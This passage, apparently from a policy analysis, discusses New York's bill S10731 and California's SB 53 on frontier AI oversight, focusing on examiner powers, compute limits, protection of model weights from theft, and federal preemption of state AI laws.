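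The examiners could fill much of the gap in DIGIT's powers if "safety practices" includes protecting weights. The term probably should include it, since every framework already covers weight security, but an examiner could still spend the whole visit on how the models behave. The sponsors could settle this by naming the weight-security clause in the bill.

The bill would also cover any frontier developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, even if it had no products to sell. This would bring in some companies whose revenue is now too low for the framework requirement to apply, but one that had spent $900 million could still hold very capable weights without being covered.

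DIGIT could limit the computing power a developer uses for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The sponsors are mainly concerned about development outpacing safety work, but DIGIT might also use this power when a developer's security was too weak. For example, if examiners found that criminals could steal a developer's current model, DIGIT could argue that the company should fix its defenses before training a more dangerous one. The developer would surely contest such an order, and DIGIT would need solid technical evidence to defend it.

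DIGIT would need staff to read the examiners' reports and the quarterly filings on automated research that the bill, S10731, requires. Its current charges on developers might cover those staff, but lawmakers would still have to approve the spending. Any estimate of the cost should be in the sponsors' memorandum for the bill. The legislative session ends at the end of 2026, so unless lawmakers pass the bill in the next few weeks, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

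### Should states do this at all?

The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote defends SB 53 as a way to deal with an "evidence dilemma". If governments regulate AI too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof of harm, the harm may be serious. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose information, which the state can use to check their claims and write better laws later. The report doesn't treat SB 53 as sufficient, and it calls for more capacity to evaluate AI systems and for governments to receive enough information about serious incidents. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report while at Carnegie, has since joined Anthropic, which the law covers.

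"Trust but verify" suits model behavior better than weight security. If a company claims that its model won't help make a weapon, researchers can test the model repeatedly and learn from each failure. The clearest evidence of failed weight security is a theft, but a skilled spy tries to leave no trace, and SB 53 doesn't require a developer that discovers a theft to report it until someone is hurt. California could follow "trust but verify" for years and collect very little evidence about where weight security is weakest. Independent tests would help because they reveal failures before a theft.

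The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, also supports mandatory transparency as a starting point. Bailey argues that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow and that disclosure holds developers to their safety commitments. He has a point about detailed security rules, since a law that required a particular kind of encryption could soon be out of date as attackers moved on to another weakness. But lawmakers could specify which attackers a developer must stop and let its engineers choose the methods. Transparency alone works well only when developers' commitments are specific.

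The White House objects to state AI laws more broadly because it believes a patchwork of rules burdens American companies. Republicans in Congress made a similar argument in 2025 for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* reports that Newsom's first group of experts replied that targeted rules in California could make compliance easier.

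For weight security, separate state laws have so far mostly duplicated paperwork, because California and New York use the same clause and neither sets a standard that could conflict with the other's. If California adopted its own baseline and New York's examiners applied a different one, a developer might have to rebuild parts of the same data center twice. The states could avoid this by agreeing on one standard and accepting the same assessor's report.

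The argument for federal oversight is stronger for defenses against attacks by foreign governments. Federal agencies collect intelligence on foreign hackers, can share classified warnings with cleared employees, and can see attacks on companies in every state. A state agency would have to rely on them for much of this anyway. But no federal agency now has a general duty to check how well AI developers protect their weights, so if California and New York gave up the task, it would probably fall back to the companies themselves.

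### The current state of federal preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on a subject, but it has not done so for frontier AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump's litigation task force can challenge state AI laws in court but cannot cancel them itself. On March 20, 2026, his administration published a policy framework recommending that Congress preempt state AI regulation, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

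The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements for AI models into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports the bill and that Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a committee vote in September. The bill's preemption clause, if it has one, would determine whether states could still demand their own reports and audits. Its definition of testing matters just as much. If Congress required only tests of what models do and barred states from adding requirements, nobody could be left responsible for checking how developers protect the weights.
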